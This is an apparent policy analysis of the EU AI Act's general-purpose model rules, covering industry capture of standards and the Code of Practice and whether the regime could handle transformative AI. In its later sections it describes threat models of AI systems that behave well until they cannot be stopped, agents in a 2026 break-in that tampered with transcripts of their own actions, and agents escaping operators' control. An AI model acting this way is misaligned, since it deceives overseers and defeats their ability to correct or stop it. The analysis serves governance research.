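|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials directly, often in private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, whose work then influences officials | 10 |
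| Information management | Companies choose what to disclose and what to withhold | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to people with prestige or a technical reputation | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists and news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies deliberately slow a process down | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

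Agenda-setting can be quite innocent, as when a company publishes its own safety policy and a regulator with nothing better uses it as a starting point. The EU's Code of Practice developed partly this way, since it resembles policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. One interviewee suggested that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law because they then have little to change, while their competitors have to catch up.

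Research funding gives companies influence less directly. Academics who study large models often need computing power that only companies can provide, which affects the questions they choose. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking at a conference with a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence. When the researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with Google's laboratory DeepMind, a large share said they had.

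Experts disagreed about the importance of the "revolving door", through which staff move between government and industry. The best-known European example is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to Mistral and one of its shareholders. He then pushed for looser rules in the AI Act, but the Act still imposes binding duties on Mistral.

The counts show how many experts thought a route important, but they do not measure how often it changed a policy. The study is mainly about the United States, and the interviews took place before the EU enforced any rules for general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. Those who feared capture mostly expected it to produce weak rules or none.

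News reports are an even less reliable measure. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles the researchers had collected themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. Some of the mechanisms, such as exaggerating what AI can do, fall well short of capture on Carpenter and Moss's test. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency but acknowledge that their study does not measure how much of it occurs.

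### Four EU cases

The table applies Carpenter and Moss's test to four cases. In each case, the Act states the public interest, so the dispute is about the test's other two parts.

| Case | Has policy moved away from the public interest? | Did industry cause the move? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's share of the standards committee | Not shown | Large presence shown, effect on the standards suspected |
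| Companies' access to the drafters of the Code | Shown for discrimination, if one accepts that it belonged on the compulsory list | Requests shown, cause suspected |
| The taskforce of companies that signed the Code | Not shown | Access shown, influence suspected |
| Lobbying over the Digital Omnibus | Partly shown, for high-risk systems only | Lobbying shown, but late standards are another likely cause |

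### Who sits on the standards committee

JTC 21, the committee that drafts European AI standards, does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 of them, mostly through LinkedIn. Of these, 55% represented companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has a reason to present the numbers in the worst light, but it explains its method. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so its count misses more than a quarter of them. Even if all the missing members came from outside industry, companies and consultancies would make up almost 40% of a committee of 200.

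Large companies can also join the national standards bodies of several countries. One unnamed expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to express similar views, then realising they all had the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader has to present the position its members have agreed on. The Commission replied that an industry majority is "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and that civil society has more experts in this work than in the work on other safety laws.

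In the best-documented dispute, large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as Europe's quality management standard, according to an expert on the committee. The Commission rejected it, partly because it treats risk as risk to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights.

The dispute delayed work on the European standard by more than a year, and some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies wanted delays. If so, the companies benefited from the dispute even though they lost it, because late standards later helped to justify postponing the high-risk duties, but nobody has shown that they planned this.

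It is very hard for outsiders to find out who proposed a clause and why the committee accepted it, because only participants receive the committee's minutes and membership list. In a reply quoted by the European Ombudsman, the Commission gave data protection and copyright as reasons for withholding the minutes.

Academics Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw want the Commission to take charge of politically contested digital standards by issuing "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would make a public body responsible for the decisions, though companies would presumably lobby the Commission instead.

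None of this will affect frontier models directly unless the Commission asks the same committee to write standards for them.

### Access to the drafters of the Code

Companies had less control over the Code of Practice. They could propose wording, but independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote it.

Model providers had better access to the expert drafters than anyone else. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, the AI Office invited providers to special workshops with the drafters. Fifteen of the invited providers, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society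 got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) adds that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

The strongest evidence of influence concerns discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess. Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording for making this assessment optional. The third draft did so, requiring companies to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

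The request and the change are both on record, but the experts also had a legal reason to make the change. The Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a small, simple model can discriminate too. The experts might have made the same change without hearing from Google or Microsoft, but outsiders can't tell because the meetings with providers were private.

Companies had further leverage because the Code was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give the companies just enough to get their signatures. Meta refused to sign even the final version.

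Three consultancies helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, the think tank CEPS, counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about these ties. Christoph Demmke, a professor who studies conflict-of-interest rules, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict. The consultants reportedly organised meetings, collected questions and summarised comments. They might have influenced which comments the experts noticed, but there is no evidence that they changed the text.

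The best-documented concessions concern discrimination and copyright. The dangers most relevant to transformative AI, including weapons and loss of control, stayed on the compulsory list. However, the final Code dropped earlier drafts' provisions to protect whistleblowers, which matter for these dangers. It refers only to an existing EU directive, which Soder and Prović say probably does not cover employees in the United States. They do not say who wanted the provisions removed.

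### The taskforce and the Omnibus

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which gives companies regular contact with the officials who apply the Code. This can be useful because a company may be the first to notice that a rule is unworkable. But officials could also learn through the taskforce which revisions the companies would refuse to sign. So far there is no public evidence that the taskforce has weakened a rule, and the suspicion of capture rests only on its membership.

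Lobbying over the AI Act began long before the Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) found that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with corporate interests, as were 66% of those held by members of the European Parliament. Despite companies' greater access, the Act still included binding duties for general-purpose models, although critics argue that lobbying weakened those duties.

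By 2025 the Commission was promising to simplify its digital laws. That year Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million lobbying on EU technology rules, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies. The figure covers all their technology lobbying, so it does not show how much they spent on the Omnibus.

Birhane and colleagues say the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call for simplification. The delay to the high-risk duties gave industry what it wanted, but the lateness of the standards was also a good reason to delay. The AI Office's new inspection powers are harder to explain by capture, since an industry in control of the process is unlikely to have asked for them.

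### Capture and more capable systems

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator depends on a manufacturer for information about its product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing equipped the MAX with software called MCAS, which could automatically push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful but did not tell the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, and 346 people died.

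The case meets Carpenter and Moss's test better than any of the European ones. The public interest in safe aircraft is obvious, and Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But the case was partly one of deception, and a regulator can be deceived while doing its best for the public. Stronger evidence of capture is in a 2020 congressional report, which found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

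Providers of general-purpose models are in a similar position to Boeing. They run most of the tests, judge whether the risk is acceptable, and report to the AI Office. A provider can also make a model more powerful after its main tests, as Boeing did with MCAS, and the Office may not find out unless the provider reassesses the model and reports the change.

The EU's position differs from the FAA's in several ways, most of them unfavourable to the EU. Boeing needed FAA certification before the MAX could carry passengers, whereas a model provider needs no approval from the AI Office. Crash investigators had wreckage and flight recorders, and authorities around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. Harm from an AI model may be much harder to trace, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. In the EU's favour, Boeing was America's only maker of large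 airliners, while the AI Office supervises several rival companies, most of them foreign. Its officials have less reason to protect these companies, except perhaps Mistral, and the rivals have some reason to expose one another.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, a large gap between what the industry and its regulators know, and the concentration of resources in a few companies. More capable AI could make all three worse. In 2023 anyone with an account could check whether a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but checking whether a model can do a month of research unaided requires long tasks, a lot of computing power and a secure place to run them. If a company uses the model only internally, outsiders may not be able to check its claims at all.

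Capture is also harder to prove when only the provider knows how dangerous its models are. Others need that knowledge to show that a rule has moved away from the public interest, and without it a weak rule may look reasonable.

Public attention and AI tools could help regulators resist industry influence. Companies usually get their way most easily on subjects that few voters follow, and very capable AI will attract a lot of attention. A small regulator could also use AI to read documents and search for inconsistencies, though it might have to buy the tools from companies it supervises. Public attention will probably help more with big decisions, such as whether to regulate internal models, than with technical ones, such as how hard testers must try to draw out a dangerous ability. Industry influence over technical decisions is therefore likely to grow.

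### How well the EU is protected

Defenders of the EU's process point out that nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the Code. This made it harder for companies to hide a bad proposal, since critics could read each draft and object. But the number of participants is a poor measure of their influence. Soder and Prović, who are fairly positive about the process, warn that wide participation can become tokenism.

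The scientific panel gives the AI Office advice from outside the industry, because its members must not have ties to AI providers. This advice helps most against capture through agenda-setting and information management, two of the routes experts named most often. It helps less if independent researchers cannot get access to the models or enough computing power to test them.

Outside evaluators can check a company's claims directly, but Wei and colleagues heard doubts about the independence of AI auditors. An evaluator that relies on companies for access or income has a reason not to upset them. The Commission could reduce this problem by choosing and paying evaluators itself, which Article 92 allows when the Commission evaluates a model. Company employees can report what evaluators never see through the AI Office's confidential channel, but an engineer in California might not use it without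 legal protection at home.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence. The study recommends building technical expertise in government and funding research with money from outside the industry. Transparency would still make capture easier to detect. For each revision of the Code, the AI Office could publish who asked for a change, what evidence they gave and why the drafters accepted or rejected it. Outsiders could then see whether Google's argument about discrimination persuaded the drafters or they already agreed with it.

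### The opposite charges

Some critics fear that strict rules will protect large companies from competition, a concern closer to Stigler's original theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes an essay in which the economist Sam Peltzman points out that even useful safety rules can have this effect. The trials that American regulators require are much easier for large drug companies to afford than for small ones, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

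Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance costs €5 million a year, it takes 0.025% of a €20 billion turnover but 10% of a €50 million one. The AI Act limits this problem by reserving its most expensive duties for models with systemic risk. A company that can pay for a training run above the compute threshold can probably also pay for safety tests, although the number of companies above the threshold is growing.

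Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those downplayed the danger. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when training runs cost a billion dollars. The other said that AI companies had not yet made a commercial success of their products, an argument that was stronger in early 2024 than it is now. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. This is mostly consistent with what happened in Europe, where Google, Meta and Microsoft asked for a weaker Code.

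*Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how companies can also avoid regulation by claiming that regulators will be captured. If people believe that any regulator will end up serving the industry, they may prefer to have none, which may be what a company wants.

Another charge is that groups concerned about catastrophic risks, often funded by a few rich donors, have too much influence. The obvious example is the Future of Life Institute, which employs Uuk, who helped shape the Act. Critics say these groups draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination.

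Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would not be regulatory capture, because the institute is not a regulated company. It is not entirely separate from such companies, however, since one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. The Code's list of compulsory risks includes loss of control but not discrimination, which is roughly what one would expect if safety groups had undue influence. Google and Microsoft also asked for this, so one cannot tell from the list alone who was responsible. A public record of requests for changes to the Code would need to include those from safety groups and other campaigners as well as companies.

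## Whether transformative systems would differ in kind

More staff, faster standards and less industry influence would help the AI Office supervise models like today's, but they would help much less if a transformative system differed from those models in kind. Driving tests and speed limits still work after a century of improvements to cars, but they would be of little use for aircraft. A critic can therefore accept most of what the Act's supporters say about the next few generations of models and still expect the regime to fail for transformative systems.

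The chapter on general-purpose models works well only if five assumptions hold:

1. Warning signs come before a disaster.
2. Fines, withdrawal or recall can undo harm, or at least contain it.
3. The provider controls its model.
4. AI develops at a speed that regulators can follow.
5. The main dangers come from commercial products and not from states or armies.

### Warning signs before a disaster

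The AI Office acts on incident reports, test results and alerts from the scientific panel. These help if something goes visibly wrong while the damage is still small. But a very capable system with harmful goals would do best to behave well until nobody could stop it, so there might be no small incidents to report before then.

Supporters can reply that 2026 was full of warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats the Hugging Face break-in as one of them. The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

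His forecast expresses a worry rather than a measurement, but if it is roughly right, the warning came less than a year before the danger. The Commission took more than three months to send OpenAI detailed questions. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions. Investigators still worked out much of what had happened, but more capable agents might leave them less to find. The incidents are therefore only weak evidence that capable systems will give warnings, though they are good evidence that clumsy ones do.

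### A recall after someone has copied the model

Withdrawal and recall work best on harm that stops when the product is gone. Most harm from software stops this way, and the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to prevent the rest. But some harm continues without the product. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, whereas people have to make, ship and administer every dose of a vaccine.

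The Code of Practice lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, as Hacker and colleagues note. A provider should therefore consider it before release, but nobody outside the company has to agree with its conclusion.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. A month later, the AI Office finds that the model gives amateurs real help in attacking power grids, and the Commission has it recalled from the EU market. The provider complies and its European customers lose access the same day, but the thieves keep theirs because they run their copy on their own chips, without the provider's filters.

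Some of the Commission's powers would still be useful:

- It could demand documents that show how the theft happened and what the model can do.
- It could test the provider's copy. The stolen one has the same abilities, so officials could tell grid operators what to prepare for.
- It could require the provider to protect its remaining models better.
- It could fine the provider for negligent security, which would give other companies a reason to improve theirs.

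None of these powers would retrieve the stolen copy. If the thieves offered it in the EU, they would become providers themselves, but they would be unlikely to file the required documentation. Criminal law would be more useful if the police could find them.

The recall might even make the attack more likely to succeed, because grid operators could no longer use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. The Commission would probably do better to restrict the model to vetted defenders.

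A theft of this kind is plausible. In a December 2026 podcast transcript, 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the host calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, but offers no proof. The same problem arises without theft when anyone can download a model.

### Whether the provider controls the model

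The Act's chapter on models addresses every measure to a provider, who must be able to carry it out. A provider can lose that ability if its model is stolen or openly released. Chan and colleagues describe another way this could happen, in which agents keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form networks that are hard to contain. The provider might then be willing to obey the Commission but unable to.

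The best reply is that a powerful model needs many specialised chips, and a runaway copy would have to find them. There is no public evidence that any model copied its own weights out of a company during the incidents of 2026, so the companies could still switch their agents off.

This makes data centres a second point of control. Chan and colleagues suggest more oversight of centres that run automated AI research, and ways to pause particular workloads in an emergency. The AI Office could ask a provider to stop its own workloads, but the chapter on models gives it no such power over an independent company that owns the chips. Control through chips will also weaken as developers learn to get the same abilities from fewer chips.

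### AI that speeds up AI research

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow compared with AI. Earlier technologies also moved faster than their regulators, but AI might be new in that it could speed up its own development.

Chan and colleagues call the extreme version of this an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

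The figure that attracted the most attention came from Anthropic, which reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Claude "leads" work when it does that work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models to make the ratings. The figure is a share of the work and does not measure any gain in speed.

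If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace. This calculation ignores both AI's help with work that people still lead and the time people spend checking what AI has done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

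Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. But Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its next generation. Both claims can be true if the acceleration is recent or smaller than a doubling, but the company's finding is a reason to treat the word "drastically" with some caution.

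Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an explosion, although they think newer systems are probably getting close. Whether one could happen depends largely on a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more AI researchers on the same chips:

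- If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient. That is more than enough to double the effort again, so each round comes sooner than the last.
- If *r* is 0.7, doubling the effort makes the software only 1.6 times as efficient, and progress gradually slows.

The paper cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation.

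It is very uncertain whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion. The estimates come from limited data, and the answer also depends on how much computing power experiments need. If they need proportionally more as models grow, the available data suggest that software improvements would not be enough. Training runs can take three months or more, some tasks may be hard to automate, and GPT-6 still fails some of the debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve. Even so, some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Judging by the title of its November update, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an explosion sooner. The update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After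 All".

If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, it would advance as much in the six months between a provider's updated reports as it now does in five years. Between the Code's kick-off meeting in September 2024 and its publication in July 2025, it would have made more than seven years of progress at today's pace. No plausible increase in the AI Office's staff would make up for that.

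Supporters have two replies. The first is that progress may never reach such a pace. Anthropic published three scenarios in June, which The Decoder summarises, and only one involves full recursive self-improvement. In another, the trend stalls. In the third, AI makes companies far more productive while people keep control of the direction. Without full recursive self-improvement, human review would still limit the pace, and a regulator would have a better chance of keeping up.

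The other reply is that regulators can start watching for an explosion now. Uuk reports that in November the AI Office gave the Act's advisory forum a review of technological developments that included the automation of AI research. But Chan and colleagues think that existing reporting rules, including the EU's Code, either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what to measure. They want standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and how companies divide their computing power. The Code's drafters could add these, and any warning they gave would be useful even if the AI Office had no power to act on it.

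### States and armies

The Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. This exclusion could leave some of the most important uses of transformative AI outside the Act. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might attack first to prevent it.

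The Act's military exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a general-purpose model with a jet engine that can power both civilian and military aircraft. A company that sells such a model in Europe has to assess it, even if a military is also a customer. At present, the most capable models come from companies with millions of civilian users, so the Act covers these models in most cases.

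That could change quickly if a government decided that a model was too valuable to share. tportal's *Von der Leyen* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign citizens' access to its most advanced models, and that Anthropic disabled them for everyone. This shows that a provider's own government can decide who uses a model, whatever the Commission thinks. If a state took over a company's best system for its own use, it would remove the system from both the market and the AI Office's reach. No revision of the Code could solve this, and even an amendment by the Parliament and the Council would bind only the EU's side.

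### Systemic risk without alignment

Some critics think the Act also lacks the right concepts. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, criticizes it for borrowing the vocabulary of AI safety without engaging with the field's basic ideas. These include alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended), control (whether people can prevent a misaligned system from doing harm) and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off).

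The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Khutsishvili thinks this definition makes sense for harms that people can foresee and count, but gives regulators false confidence about systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. She prefers provisional categories and regular revision to fixed definitions.

The complaint is partly wrong. A recital of the Act mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the Code requires its signatories to assess the risk of loss of control. The Code also lists misalignment and harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals as sources of risk, so it covers corrigibility without using the word.

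The problem has been named, but no accepted test shows that a model will still accept correction once it is capable enough to refuse. By contrast, a provider can count how often a model helps with a dangerous request. Hacker and colleagues report that other scholars have called systemic-risk duties "risk theatre", because they can give an appearance of control while the real risk stays uncertain. That criticism is strongest for alignment, where a company could write a thorough, honest report and still not know whether its model was safe. Better legal definitions would not help much, because the missing knowledge is scientific.

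### Licences, safety cases, pacing and treaties

If some of the five assumptions fail, the EU may need rules that act earlier or reach further. Critics and researchers have proposed four main kinds:

| Alternative | When it could stop a dangerous model | Could it cover military projects? | What the EU has now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before training | Before the model exists | Only if governments license themselves | A duty to notify the Commission about large training runs |
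| Safety case during training | At each agreed stage | Only if governments accept outside review | A safety report, due by release, that needs no approval |
| Agreed pacing | When development exceeds a limit | Only if governments join | Nothing comparable |
| International treaty | Depends on its terms | Yes, in principle | Support for talks |

A licence works like a building permit, in that a developer may not begin without one. This protects best against irreversible harm. But the licensing authority would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, so it would mostly judge the company's security and track record. Licensing also gives officials great power over the market. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism for slowing AI development could let a government slow every company except the one it favours.

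A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long relied on them. Regulators could require an AI company to show at set points in a training run that its safeguards were adequate for the abilities the model might gain next, and to stop if it could not. This would require fewer changes to the current rules than the other options, because the Code already asks providers to justify their decisions and to stop developing a model whose risk they find unacceptable. The main additions would be earlier deadlines and someone outside the company with the power to refuse approval. But a safety case depends on reliable tests, and alignment is currently difficult to test.

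Pacing limits how fast capabilities may grow. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities should pause certain work, tell other developers, and resume only once it has adequate safeguards. The other developers would pause related work too. Such an agreement could be illegal, because EU competition law forbids companies from agreeing to restrict innovation or shut out newcomers. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards might still be acceptable. A limit set by law would largely avoid the conflict with competition law.

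A treaty is the only one of the four that addresses the fifth assumption, because it could in principle cover states and armies. It is also the hardest to get. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. But President Trump calls the existential risks of AI a "hoax".

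The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but they will have 56 Senate seats, and a treaty needs 67 Senate votes and a president willing to ratify it. American legislation is not much closer to passing. Several bipartisan bills would require tests before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam notes in *United States* that none has passed.

### Amodei's proposal and the Commission's answer

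In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps to slow the development of frontier AI. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check how models are trained as well as the finished product. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wanted companies to spend the extra time on alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*).

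Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still opposed a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. The EU already has versions of the first two, but no speed limit.

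Amodei has an obvious interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown could protect the leader from its rivals, which is a good reason for public authorities to set the limits but a poor reason to have no limits.

Governments were less enthusiastic about the plan than Amodei's competitors were. Trump rejected a slowdown. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

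The Commission answered that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, as Soares reported. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU favoured innovation that complied with the Act. He added that companies had to prove their services were safe, and left them to decide whether to stop developing an unsafe model (Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*).

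This did not really address Amodei's proposal. The Commission can enforce safeguards on a model, but it has no power to limit how fast the whole industry moves. Regnier's remark about proof also fits a safety case better than the Act, which lets a provider release a model before the AI Office has read its report. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, seemed less certain that the existing rules were enough. That same week she said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to pace the technology.

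### A foundation or a substitute

People disagree about whether the Act makes these alternatives easier or harder to adopt, and the history of American drug law gives some support to both sides. From 1906, federal law punished false labelling but let companies sell a medicine without showing that it was safe. A stronger bill introduced in 1933 stalled. In 1937 a company sold a syrup called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. Inspectors working under the old law recovered most of the remaining stock, and within a year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. The weak law had created an agency that could enforce a stronger one, but Congress didn't pass the stronger law until after the deaths.

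Those who see the Act as a foundation can point to similar advantages. A licensing authority or a reviewer of safety cases would need access to models, specialists who can test them, legal powers over foreign companies and a record of which forecasts proved accurate. The EU has begun to build all of these. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal lawmaking, so governments have to prepare their measures in advance. An office that already receives safety reports is a much better starting point for that work than a new one.

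Those who see the Act as a substitute fear that politicians will treat existing rules as a reason not to write better ones. The phrase "Everything in place" is some evidence for this, and so is the Digital Omnibus, in which the Parliament and the Council reopened the Act in 2026 without adding any form of approval before release. According to a *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises, the commissioners had still not decided by late September whether to strengthen regulation, partly because they feared the cost if other countries did not follow.

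But it is hard to show that the Act caused this hesitation. The United States has no comparable federal law and has been no quicker to adopt licensing, and both are reluctant because they fear losing the AI race. The Act also has not stopped the EU from supporting an international monitoring body. In November, a "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe" was presented by one of its authors to the board of member-state representatives, so at least some officials are thinking beyond the current rules.

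On balance, the Act looks more like a foundation for stronger rules than a substitute for them, though an uneven one. It is most useful for safety cases, which could develop from the Code's reports if legislators gave the AI Office power to withhold approval. It helps somewhat with licensing and pacing, mainly by providing information about training runs and people who can interpret it. It offers very little for a treaty that covers armies, beyond test methods and some experience of checking companies' claims. The risk that it will become a substitute is greatest while AI remains profitable and incidents remain small, because each year without a major incident will then look like proof that the present rules are enough.
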